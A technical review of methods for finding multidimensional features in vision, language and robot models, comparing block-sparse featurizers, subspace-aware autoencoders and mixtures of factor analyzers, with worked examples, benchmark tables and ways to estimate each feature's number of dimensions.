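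To score a featurizer, each shape was matched to the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence. The score is R², the share of the variance in the shape's true contribution that this block reproduced. The three block-sparse variants averaged between 0.93 and 0.97. A fit that used the true active subspaces reached 0.99, which is effectively the ceiling. A standard sparse autoencoder reached about 0.53, even though it could combine as many atoms for each shape as the shape's rank.

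SMixAE, which Francel (2026) developed to find manifolds in language models, scored 0.71. Francel had already noted that it did poorly on this task. SMixAE passes the activation through a rectifier, which shrinks negative values, and compresses the result into many small groups of coordinates called experts. It then keeps the experts with the largest norms across a batch of inputs. Removing the rectifier and selecting experts separately for each input raised the score to 0.85. Mixtures of factor analyzers, which assign an activation to one region instead of adding several contributions, did worse than the standard autoencoder.

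These results show that the encoders can separate overlapping subspaces when the data are sparse sums of points on manifolds. The settings were favourable, though, because Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best combination of block number, block size and sparsity. The vanilla variant did best with 256 four-dimensional blocks, four of them active at a time. Four was also the true number of active shapes, which is unknown for a real network.

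### Curves in InceptionV1

Fel and colleagues ran their first test on a real network with InceptionV1, an image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves in a particular range of angles, and sparse autoencoders later found atoms for angles that no neuron covered. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks, and one block was active for curves at every angle.

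As an artificial curve rotated through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. This loop can be split into harmonics, each of which lies in a plane. The first harmonic goes round once per full turn and carried 59 per cent of the variance. The second goes round twice and carried 18 per cent. It has the same value for curves that differ by half a turn, which would explain why some families of curve neurons in the network respond the same way after a 180-degree rotation. The third repeats every 120 degrees and carried 12 per cent.

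Any closed loop is a sum of harmonics, so finding some variance in the higher ones proves little. To check whether the block itself had created them, the researchers kept only the first harmonic of its input, replaced the rest with noise of the same total energy, and ran the result through the block. The second and third harmonics then each carried about 0.04 per cent of the variance. They had carried 26 and 17 per cent in the network's original response to curves, before the block selected its part, so the block had not created them.

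This is good evidence that one block can capture a whole feature that neurons and atoms split into pieces. It also suggests that a circular feature may not fit in a plane. The angle of a curve is a single number, but the three main harmonics take up six dimensions, so a method with two-dimensional blocks would have had to split them.

### Light, arches and pretzels

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun study DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels. They describe a block that responds to arches in both viaducts and churches. The activation moves smoothly through the block's subspace from the foot of an arch to the top. On average, the blocks used between two and four dimensions.

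To look for physical properties, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a simulated sun and varied the sun's direction and height. They ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another the amount of shadow, and both were active for all twelve models. Training used no information about light, but the researchers needed the lighting data to pick out these two blocks. The match to the true brightness is in the block's norm, which is a single number, so it doesn't by itself require a multidimensional feature.

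In a broader test, the researchers searched for the one block that best detected each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Blocks did better than atoms at every level of sparsity. The comparison somewhat favours blocks, because the researchers used the class labels to fit the best direction within each block, whereas an atom has only one direction. Maps of where each concept was active were also much smoother for blocks, about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks than for single directions when 64 units were active. We would expect this if a block stays active across neighbouring parts of an image that share an object or a patch of light.

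Finally, they tried to control SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They asked for a picture of a pretzel and, during four steps of generation, set a pretzel block's contribution to values that occur in real activations. Different positions in the block produced pretzels with different twists and braids. They also fitted a grid to the curved cloud of activations in other blocks and generated one image for each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar hats or cups of coffee, and the angle of a brim or the pattern of the milk changed gradually across the grid. This shows that position in a block can affect the output, which cannot be established from activation statistics alone. However, the evidence is mostly visual, and the researchers did not measure whether the altered activations stay within their normal range but inferred it from the method's assumptions.

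### Subspace-aware autoencoders for language

Fel and colleagues worked with image models. They suspect that applying blocks directly to language or video would again assume the wrong structure, because features in those domains may be hierarchical, or may change over time in ways that a sum of independent manifolds does not capture. Dalili and Mahdavi nevertheless applied the same principle to language models, with encouraging but mixed results.

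Their proof that too few active atoms force a feature to split also gives a lower bound on the number of atoms needed. For a feature with d dimensions and k active atoms, where k is smaller than d, this bound grows in proportion to (1/ε)^((d − k)/k), where ε is the permitted error relative to the feature's size. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 with one active atom, but only doubles it with three.

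The usual sparsity penalty creates a separate incentive to split a subspace among extra atoms. For example, suppose there are two atoms along the axes, and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. The best code for the point (0.6, 0.8) is then (0.5, 0.7), because the penalty shrinks each weight by 0.1. The remaining error, (0.1, 0.1), lies along the diagonal. Adding an atom in that direction lowers the loss from 0.130 to 0.099, even though the first two atoms already span the plane.

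The argument about the penalty does not apply to autoencoders that keep a fixed number of atoms, but Dalili and Mahdavi observed fragmentation in those too, on artificial data. When they reduced the number of active atoms from 64 to 32, the number of atoms that carried 90 per cent of a 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, and reconstruction worsened. For a four-dimensional feature, the count stayed near 8.

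Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder closely resembles the vanilla block-sparse featurizer. A learned encoder produces a vector for each group, and the autoencoder keeps the groups whose vectors have the largest norms. A penalty shrinks dimensions that a group does not need. They proved that, for one feature whose points are spread evenly over a sphere, the loss is lowest when a single group spans exactly that feature's subspace. The theorem covers only one feature and one active group, so it doesn't show that a trained encoder will choose the right groups when several features are present.

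For GPT-2 Small, they trained an autoencoder with 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 active groups per token. They compared it with three kinds of standard autoencoder that also had 24,576 directions and a target of 120 active coordinates.

| Measure | Subspace-aware | Best standard autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved quality of next-token prediction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
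| Mean absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption is a form of splitting in which a feature's main atoms are weak or inactive on some inputs and other atoms represent the feature instead. The first-letter test measures this for features such as "starts with S". Another test measures how well a unit identifies the members of a concept family, such as weekdays, countries, colors or animals. For weekdays, the researchers chose the group that best detected them and trained a linear classifier to identify the particular day from the group's six coordinates. The comparison with standard autoencoders is fair because they could use up to six atoms, and it provides the clearest evidence that a group represents the variation within a concept.

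The result for family absorption is less clear because a whole group counted as one unit, whereas the standard autoencoders had to represent the family with individual atoms. With groups of two directions instead of six, family absorption rose from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, close to the rate for the best standard autoencoder. The smaller groups lost much less of their advantage on the first-letter test, which scored individual coordinates for every model.

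The new autoencoder also reconstructed activations less accurately. Replacing the original activations with its reconstructions lost 1.3 per cent of the prediction score, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 per cent for the standard autoencoders. Written explanations were also somewhat less accurate, and Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group with several related values may be hard to describe in one sentence. One GPT-2 group was active for days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six-dimensional subspace. Whether this group is one temporal feature or several merged ones depends on how a feature is defined. Engels and colleagues' definition would make it a mixture if the four categories never occurred together and lay in separate lower-dimensional parts of the subspace.

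In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found a complete ring of months, in calendar order, inside one group. Eight groups responded to the names of months, and two of them accounted for 67 per cent of the eight groups' total norm. The standard autoencoder had 77 month atoms, and the top 12 accounted for 28 per cent of their total norm. The months were therefore split much less across groups than across atoms, though they still did not fit into a single group.

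They then intervened on the group that best detected each concept. In prompts where the model would normally name a month, removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace lowered the probability that it named any month from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. Removing control subspaces left the probability at 84.7 per cent or more. In prompts where a month was unlikely, adding a vector from the group raised the probability from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent. Weekdays gave similar results. These tests show that the groups affect whether the model names a month, but they don't show whether the coordinates within a group determine which month it names. In a separate intervention, moving activations around the rings of days and months changed the model's calendar predictions.

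Fragmentation also makes training slower because it requires more activations, which can take a long time to produce. For a million tokens in Mistral 7B, producing the activations took about 25 times as long as training the autoencoder on them. If a feature is divided among N atoms with one active at a time, at least about N log N examples are needed before every atom is likely to have been active at least once. In the simple case of one feature on a sphere, the number of examples that is enough to estimate the whole subspace grows only with the square of its dimension, apart from a small logarithmic factor.

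*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) later applied blocks to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, and compared the blocks with standard sparse autoencoders. The blocks found features for perception, language, the robot's sense of its own body, the state of the task and progress through an episode. They also captured the geometry of these features better than single directions did. Fel and colleagues had suggested that some settings, such as robot models, might need their own variant of the method, in this case because the models' activations follow a path through time.

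### Why blocks still split

Learning blocks directly does not eliminate splitting. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the Grassmannian variant on artificial data much like that of Fel and colleagues, with 128 features and four active in each sample. They used 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept four active, which they expected to be ideal. Average recovery was 0.77, compared with 0.65 or less for regrouped atoms. Fel and colleagues reported 0.93 to 0.97, possibly higher because these were the best results from a search over settings.

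The researchers trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random starting point. A single block almost always recovered line segments, spheres, helices and tori well. For the other shapes, recovering at least 80 per cent of a feature's variance took one block, two blocks or more than eight, depending on the run. The researchers counted more than eight as failure. For every feature, a single block reached the 80 per cent threshold in at least one run.

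Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting. With 128, there was one block for each feature, but training still did not match them one to one. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight active blocks for four active features, every feature split. This is a serious problem for real networks, where the number of active features is unknown and probably varies between inputs.

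When a standard autoencoder tiles a circle, its atoms cover different regions of the same plane. Split blocks instead tend to cover perpendicular parts of the feature's subspace, so each captures only part of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of split blocks through training. At first, both blocks in a pair moved towards the same feature and their subspaces became more alike. The subspaces then diverged until they were almost perpendicular.

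The likely explanation is that both blocks first learn the directions in which the feature varies most. Each block is then updated only on samples where it is active, which reinforces the differences between the two. Once each covers something the other misses, removing either would increase the error. But perpendicular blocks would reconstruct the feature best by being active together, and with a limit of four active blocks, that would leave only two for everything else. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand why the arrangement survives.

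### Tournament Top-K

They used this pattern to design a new selection rule, Tournament Top-K, which makes overlapping blocks compete. After about 16 passes through the data, training proceeds as follows for each sample:

1. Go through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. If a block's overlap with one that is already selected exceeds 0.1, skip it and record a win for the selected block. Otherwise select it.
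3. Stop when k blocks have been selected.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, give the one with more wins permanent priority over the other.

The overlap score compares only the directions that the blocks use. Two thresholds are necessary because many pairs overlap early in training and later learn different features. At that early stage, they look the same as pairs that will split one feature, and a threshold of 0.1 is right only about a third of the time.

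The temporary contests help distinguish blocks that share a feature from blocks for different features. If two blocks share a feature, the winner varies by sample. Since they can no longer be active together, each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone. Their subspaces therefore become more alike until the overlap passes 0.5, and one block takes over permanently. Blocks for different features continue to develop separately and stop competing.

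Changing only the selection rule raised the share of manifolds that were well recovered from 0.77 to 0.90 on the artificial data with correlated features. But the rule treats strongly overlapping blocks as duplicates, so it could suppress one of two distinct features if a network stored them in overlapping subspaces and used both on the same input.

Blocks can also merge features. When every block had three dimensions, Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight-line features in a single block. Their attempts to train blocks of mixed sizes failed. Merging was a particular problem when they used one set of blocks to describe two models at once. A block often held one feature found only in the first model and another found only in the second, each in its own dimensions. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer.

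In real vision models, the researchers found blocks dedicated to properties such as color, position and orientation. But in DINOv3 and in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, most features were split among several blocks. To see the effect of removing a feature, the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once. The single blocks for curves or lighting may therefore be unusually clean examples.

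Another approach gives training some information about what belongs together. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in images as stand-ins for concepts. In a comparison of all 75 groups in each model, its groups had the most coherent specific meanings of four matched methods. One group, for example, responded to baseball gloves across different images. However, the guidance reintroduces a choice about what to look for, and the paper notes that a model's concepts can also be properties shared by many kinds of object.

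## Can activations be described as regions with their own local directions?

Block-sparse methods rebuild an activation by adding contributions from several subspaces. A mixture of factor analyzers instead treats the activation as a point in one region of the activation space. Each region has a centre and a few directions in which activations vary around it. Ideally, one region would contain the activations for weekdays, and position within it would distinguish Tuesday from Friday. Ghahramani and Hinton described how to fit such mixtures in 1996, and *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applied them to language models. Training uses only unlabelled activations.

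### Centres, local directions and noise

Factor analysis explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors plus noise. In the mixture, each region k has its own factor analysis:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre, and the columns of the matrix Wₖ are its local directions, or loadings. The vector z contains one standard normal number for each local direction, and ε is noise that is independent in each coordinate. The activations in region k therefore follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance

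Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances, the same for all regions. The low rank of WₖWₖᵀ keeps the model affordable. With activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, a full covariance matrix would take about 8.4 million numbers per region, while ten local directions take 40,960.

The density of the whole mixture is

p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ),

where πₖ is the weight of region k and N is the Gaussian density. Training adjusts the weights, centres, local directions and noise by gradient descent to make the training activations as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives each region's responsibility, the probability that it produced the activation:

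Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ).

The best estimate of the activation's position within region k is ẑₖ = WₖᵀCₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ). The reconstruction is the responsibility-weighted average of μₖ + Wₖẑₖ over all regions. When one region has nearly all the responsibility, the activation splits into a centre, a local offset and a remainder. As with blocks, only the subspace spanned by the local directions has a definite meaning.

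### Two regions in a plane

Suppose that region A extends mainly horizontally and region B mainly vertically. Both have weight ½, and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate. For the activation x = (6, 2), the model gives these values:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (2, 1) | (9, 1) |
| Local direction | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Covariance | diag(10, 1) | diag(1, 10) |
| Distance from x to the centre | 4.12 | 3.16 |
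| Weight times density at x | 0.00686 | 0.00027 |
| Responsibility | 0.963 | 0.037 |

The activation is closer to B's centre, so a method that compares only distances, such as k-means clustering, would assign it to B. The mixture gives A a higher probability because points four units to the side are common in A, while points three units to the side are rare in B.

Within A, the estimated position is 3 × 4/10 = 1.2, which gives a local offset of (3.6, 0). The activation then splits as follows:

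(6, 2) = (2, 1) + (3.6, 0) + (0.4, 1)

The last term is the remainder. It includes 0.4 of the horizontal distance because the model attributes part of that distance to noise.

A region like this can capture the plane of the weekday circle but not the circle itself, because a Gaussian is densest at its centre, where no weekday lies. A Gaussian cloud is also reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition. To see the circle, researchers would have to plot the activations' positions within the region or combine several regions that each cover an arc.

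### Regions in Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large text collection, and set its initial centres by running k-means on a sample of 4 million. They gave every region ten local directions, regardless of its contents.

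Some regions are broad, such as one in Llama that covers genres of fiction. Moving an activation towards the centre of this region promoted words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Adding one of its local directions promoted "fantasy" and "adventure", and adding another promoted "detective" and "espionage". Other regions are narrow, such as one for the token "National", where the local directions separate sports leagues from government bodies.

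The researchers had an AI model label 50 regions from each mixture. In Gemma, larger mixtures had a greater share of narrow regions, while in Llama most regions stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. Local directions in broad regions more often separated meanings, and those in narrow regions more often separated forms, such as upper and lower case. The region labels are more reliable than the direction labels. Human annotators agreed perfectly on whether regions were broad or narrow, but their agreement on directions was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

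A single concept often covers several regions, so regions can split a concept much as atoms and blocks do. In one example, happiness and surprise had separate but nearby regions, and the researchers had to link neighbouring centres to recover the broader concept of emotions.

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each decomposition people could interpret, weighting each part by its length. The mixture scored 0.96 and sparse autoencoders scored 0.29, but the tests differed. An autoencoder's atom counted as interpretable if its published description fitted the context, while a local offset counted if the activation and its neighbours in the region shared a clear concept that was weak or absent in the most distant points.

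### Locating known variables

MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether researchers can isolate and change a variable in a model. The four tasks concern a place's continent, its country, its language, and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For the mixture and the sparse autoencoder, a supervised procedure learned a mask that selects which parts of each decomposition to swap between prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Gemma-2-2B first and Llama-3.1-8B second.

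| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Principal components | Mixture | Mask alone | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7, 70.6 | 70.0, 74.0 | 85.7, 81.6 | 69.7, 78.1 | 84.2, 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9, 56.8 | 56.0, 57.0 | 64.0, 67.3 | 58.0, 63.1 | 69.7, 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1, 57.6 | 53.0, 54.0 | 60.0, 62.8 | 65.0, 60.4 | 67.7, 64.1 |
| Option position | 64.9, 65.6 | 77.9, 74.3 | 80.2, 70.5 | 82.1, 75.0 | 92.0, 91.7 |

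The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder in all eight comparisons and came close to distributed alignment search, the supervised method, on the facts about places. However, the researchers used smaller mixtures than those described above, with 25 to 250 regions. They trained them on the benchmark's own prompts and reported the best settings, which gave the mixture an advantage over autoencoders trained on general text.

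Dividing the space into regions also explains only part of the results. On the facts about places, a single factor analyzer did as well as the mixture. On option position, the single analyzer scored only about 35 per cent in both language models. In Gemma, using the mixture's centres without its local directions lowered the score from 80 to 39 per cent. Shafran and colleagues conclude that complex variables need local structure. But principal components, which are also a single set of directions for the whole space, reached 77.9 and 74.3 per cent. The single analyzer may have failed because it had only 25 or 50 directions.

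### Steering towards a centre

To steer a model, Shafran and colleagues replace an activation x with (1 − α)x + αμₖ, which moves it part of the way to a region's centre. They generated text from the prompt "I think that" at 15 steering strengths, and an AI judge rated how fluent the text was and how well it matched the region's description. They kept the best combined score for each region. The median of these scores was about twice that of sparse autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although the mixture did worse at Llama's layer 8. The mixture also beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that uses the average difference between examples with and without a concept. The mixture's text matched the concepts better but was usually slightly less fluent.

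*Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in two models that process both images and text. People rated 80 outputs for fluency and how well they matched the concept. Steering towards centres had a median score of 1.64 out of 2, compared with 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt and 0.31 for a sparse autoencoder. These tests used only the centres, not the local directions.

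The researchers also tested the local coordinates by matching photographs with pictures of the written names of 1,000 object classes. In a late layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, 14.9 per cent of matches were correct using raw activations, compared with 48.6 per cent using responsibilities combined with local coordinates.

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests whole regions more directly. It samples random points from each method's representation of a concept, moves activations towards those points and scores the resulting text from 0 to 2. A high score requires fluent text that follows the prompt, stays on the concept and covers many of its values. Across six concepts in Gemma-3-1B, the mixture averaged 1.40 and sparse autoencoders averaged 0.99. Subspaces fitted directly to examples of each concept and centred on those examples scored 1.54 to 1.59.

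A baseline of random points around a concept's average activation, with no preferred directions, scored 1.39, so much of the benefit in this model comes from the choice of centre. The same baseline did substantially worse in the other three models, where the directions seem to matter more.

The weekday scores were uneven:

| Model | Mixture | Sparse autoencoder | Subspaces fitted to weekday examples |
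|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.34 | 0.61 | 1.77 to 1.81 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.51 | 1.31 | 1.76 to 1.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 1.40 | 1.75 to 1.81 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.55 | 0.54 | 1.70 to 1.72 |

Appapogu and colleagues trained the mixtures on general text and then used labels to choose one region for the weekdays. They do not explain the failure in Llama. The weekdays may be spread over several regions in that model, or they may have chosen the wrong region.

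### Why a mixture cannot add features

Fel and colleagues object that a mixture wrongly assumes each activation comes from one region, which makes it a block-sparse model with exactly one active block. Under superposition, several features contribute to an activation at once. The responsibilities can be spread over several regions, but this reflects uncertainty about which region produced the activation, not the presence of several features.

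Suppose one feature contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1) when both are present. A weighted average of the two features has the form (w, 1 − w), so its coordinates add up to 1, but the activation's add up to 2. The closest average is (0.5, 0.5), which contains only half of each feature. Local offsets along the two features do not solve this. Offsets that doubled both features would average to (1, 1), but the method finds each offset by projecting the activation, which gives at most (1, 0) and (0, 1).

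The mixture could include a third region centred on (1, 1), but it would then need a separate region for every combination of features. In the synthetic data that Fel and colleagues used to test block-sparse featurizers, each activation is the sum of 4 out of 128 features, which allows about 10.7 million combinations.

On these data, the mixture recovered an average of 0.38 of the variance in each feature's contribution, less than a standard sparse autoencoder did. Its reconstruction of the whole activation levelled off at about 0.47, so separating the features was not the only difficulty.

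Fel and colleagues then kept the subspaces that the mixture had learned but combined them differently. For each activation, they selected the few subspaces that fitted best and found the sum of points in them closest to the activation. Recovery rose to 0.88. The mixture had therefore learned mostly useful subspaces, and the main problem was averaging them. But the procedure could include brief further training, which may account for some of the improvement.

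### Are real activations like the synthetic ones?

The synthetic test measures whether a method can recover the separate parts of a sum when those parts are known. It cannot show that real activations are such sums, which Bhalla and colleagues' additive model assumes.

The test is also especially hard for a mixture because every combination of features is equally likely. In text, some combinations are far more common than others, so 32,000 regions might cover many of the ones that matter. Reconstruction errors on Wikipedia text are consistent with this:

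| Layer | Mixture with 32,000 regions | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders always had the lower error, but in their figures this is true at only two of the four layers. At Llama's layer 8, k-means with only 1,000 centres reached an error of 0.007, which suggests a problem with the autoencoder there. At the other three layers, the mixture came fairly close or did slightly better. These errors are absolute, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.47 on synthetic data.

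However, regions can reconstruct activations accurately without separating the features those activations contain. For example, the centre of a region for weekdays in texts about travel could combine the contributions of both concepts without revealing that they are two features.

The steering results are compatible with such bundles, because steering tests whether the model writes about a theme when its activation moves towards a centre. A control experiment supports treating a centre as a location rather than as one term in a sum. When Shafran and colleagues added a centre to the activation, as they would add a feature, instead of moving the activation towards it, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.124.

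The localization benchmark tests the objection more directly. An activation for a place can carry its continent, country and language at once, and the task is to change one of them. The mixture's good scores show that its parts can help isolate a variable in a real model, even though it failed on the synthetic data. But the parts were chosen with the help of labels, and continent, country and language are closely related. None of the benchmarks measures how well the mixture separates several unrelated features in one activation without labels.

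The two views could be combined. Fel and colleagues suggest a probabilistic model that switches on several factor analyzers at once, which would allow sums while keeping a local description of each feature.

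## How can a method find the number of dimensions of each feature?

Most of the methods described so far require the researcher to choose the number of dimensions. Shafran and colleagues gave every region ten local directions, and block-sparse featurizers give every block the same size, although one feature may need a single direction and another six. Ideally, a method would estimate the number for each feature from the activations. Reconstruction error, the usual measure of success, cannot provide this estimate because it keeps falling as subspaces grow.

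### Why better reconstruction does not reveal the rank

Suppose the weekday circle has a radius of 1 and lies in a four-dimensional space, with noise of variance 0.01 in every coordinate. The best line through the data captures 49 per cent of the variance, the best plane 98.1 per cent, the best three-dimensional subspace 99.0 per cent, and all four dimensions 100 per cent. The circle needs only two dimensions, but the error keeps falling as dimensions are added because a larger subspace can reproduce whatever a smaller one inside it can.

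In this example, the error suddenly levels off after the second dimension, which shows that the feature has two dimensions. But in a real network, a third dimension might contain noise, a weak part of the same feature or part of a different feature, and any of these would lower the error.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3, with 1 to 32 dimensions per block. Reconstruction improved with larger blocks, more blocks and more active blocks, so it could not identify a best size. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* measured the effect on a model's output instead. It replaced activations in the robot model MolmoAct2 with their reconstructions and measured how much the likelihood of the recorded actions changed. Larger blocks also did better on this measure when the number of active blocks was fixed, so it could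 not identify a best size either.

### Blocks that are too small or too large

A block with too few dimensions cannot represent its whole feature, so other blocks have to represent the rest. Dalili and Mahdavi showed this on artificial activations, each the sum of four features out of 256. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions, and the autoencoder kept four blocks active.

| True dimensions of the feature | Groups of 8: groups needed | Groups of 8: variance explained | Groups of 16: groups needed | Groups of 16: variance explained |
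|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 97.6% | 1.0 | 98.4% |
| 12 | 2.0 | 84.1% | 1.0 | 97.8% |
| 16 | 2.1 | 83.0% | 1.2 | 95.6% |

Features larger than a group had to split across several groups. Reconstruction also got worse, probably because a feature that uses two of the four active groups leaves too few for the other features.

These figures count groups per feature, not features per group, so they would not reveal the kind of merging that Jerpelea and Ananthram observed. They therefore can't establish that larger blocks are always safer. A limit on the number of active blocks can encourage merging. If two active features share a block, they use only one of the permitted blocks, and the featurizer can use the spare one to reduce the remaining error. The shared block's norm then no longer shows which of its features is present.

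The best group size can also depend on the kind of feature. With 30 active coordinates in GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared 15 active groups of two directions with 5 active groups of six. The small groups had less absorption on first letters (7.7 per cent compared with 14.9), but the large groups had less on concept families such as weekdays and countries (7.9 per cent compared with 19.3). With 60 active coordinates, the large groups still had less absorption on concept families, but the two sizes were about equal on first letters.

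### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle provides a criterion that can get worse as blocks grow. It treats a featurizer as a way to compress activations. Someone who wants to send the activations to another person, with a permitted error δ, should prefer the featurizer that needs the fewest bits. Fel and colleagues add up four costs for each activation:

total = support + code + residual + dictionary.

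The support term is the number of bits needed to name the active blocks. There are about 41 billion ways to choose 4 blocks out of 1,000, so naming one choice takes about 35 bits. If each block has three directions, the same dictionary contains 3,000 atoms, and 4 active blocks contain 12 of them. A sparse autoencoder that could choose any 12 atoms would need about 110 bits to name them. Both codes send 12 coordinates, but the block code uses about 75 fewer bits because each label covers three coordinates. The autoencoder's freedom to choose atoms individually is worthwhile only if it saves more than 75 bits elsewhere in the code.

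The code cost is for the coordinates within the active blocks. A coordinate with variance σ² costs ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, or nothing if its variance is below δ. A variance of 16δ therefore costs 2 bits, and a variance of 4δ costs 1 bit. The total for each block is multiplied by the fraction of inputs on which the block is active. (In their calculations, the researchers replaced σ²/δ with 1 + σ²/δ, which avoids a sudden change at δ.)

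The residual cost applies the same formula to whatever the blocks don't reconstruct. A larger block usually lowers this cost but raises the code cost because it has more coordinates to encode.

Finally, the recipient needs the dictionary itself. Specifying a b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes b(d − b) numbers. The formula counts ½ log₂ N bits for each number and divides the total by the number of activations, N. For example, 8,192 three-dimensional blocks in the 768 dimensions of DINOv3 require 18.8 million numbers. With 100 million activations, this adds only 2.5 bits per activation.

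The number of dimensions found depends on δ, so Fel and colleagues measured how much error could be added to DINOv3's activations before performance dropped. They rounded the activations more and more coarsely and fed them to linear classifiers trained on the originals. Performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions hardly fell until the rounded activations preserved only about 80 per cent of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90 per cent of the variance to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy. The main analysis therefore allowed an error of 20 per cent.

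At this level, the Grassmannian variant gave the shortest description with two to four dimensions per block, and the best block size fell as the dictionary grew from 4,096 to 32,768 blocks. A feature in DINOv3 doesn't lose dimensions when researchers train a featurizer with a larger dictionary, but Fel and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks. The best block size therefore partly reflects how the dictionary divides the features.

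The best block size also differed between variants. The vanilla variant did best with blocks of one, two or three dimensions, so in some settings single directions were the most economical choice. The group lasso variant tolerated the largest blocks. The researchers consider the general trend reliable but not any particular value, because the differences near each minimum were small and they tried only nine block sizes.

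These optima balance a residual cost that falls as blocks get larger against code and dictionary costs that rise. Savings in support bits don't affect them, because Fel and colleagues kept the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed when they varied the block size. Each optimum is a single size for the whole dictionary, so it could be the best compromise even if few features had exactly that many dimensions.

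### Stable rank

Another approach is to give every block plenty of room and measure how much of it the block uses. Counting the dimensions with any variance would not help, since noise gives all of them some. The stable rank instead weighs each dimension by its strength:

stable rank = ‖A‖_F² / σ₁².

Here A can be a matrix with a row for each input that activates the block and a column for each coordinate of the block's code. The numerator is the sum of the squared singular values, and σ₁ is the largest singular value. If the singular values are 10, 5 and 1, the ordinary rank is 3, but the stable rank is (100 + 25 + 1)/100 = 1.26. A block whose codes all lie on one line has stable rank 1, and a block that uses b dimensions equally has stable rank b.

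Fel and colleagues found that the mean stable rank in DINOv3 levelled off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. They concluded that the model's features have about three dimensions on average, and suggested that this may reflect the visual and spatial nature of its tasks. In their online account, which gives an average over 32,000 concepts, they say they "would not call this a final answer".

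Stable rank can understate a feature's number of dimensions because it heavily discounts the weaker ones. In InceptionV1's curve block, for example, the three main harmonics take up six dimensions and account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. If each harmonic's variance is split evenly over its two dimensions, the strongest single dimension accounts for 29.5 per cent. The stable rank is then 100/29.5, or about 3.4, so a feature with six substantial dimensions would fall within the range of two to four.

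Other common measures give quite different numbers of dimensions for the same block. In the table below, v stands for the variances of the dimensions, which are proportional to the squared singular values. The last column assumes that the 3.6 per cent of variance beyond the fourth harmonic is spread evenly over the block's remaining eight dimensions.

| Measure | Formula | Singular values 10, 5, 1 | Curve block |
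|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of the covariance | Σv² / (largest v)² | 1.06 | 2.3 |
| Stable rank of the codes | Σv / largest v | 1.26 | 3.4 |
| Participation ratio | (Σv)² / Σv² | 1.49 | 5.0 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of v/Σv | 1.72 | 6.9 |

The first row matters because Fel and colleagues, in their appendix, define stable rank using the covariance of the codes, which discounts weak dimensions even more. They also report that the effective rank of the 16-dimensional DINOv3 blocks was about 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants and below 3 for the group lasso variant. The same blocks therefore use about three dimensions or about ten, depending on the measure.

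None of these measures shows whether the network needs the weak dimensions. For example, some neurons appear to rely on the curve block's second harmonic, even though it is much weaker than the first.

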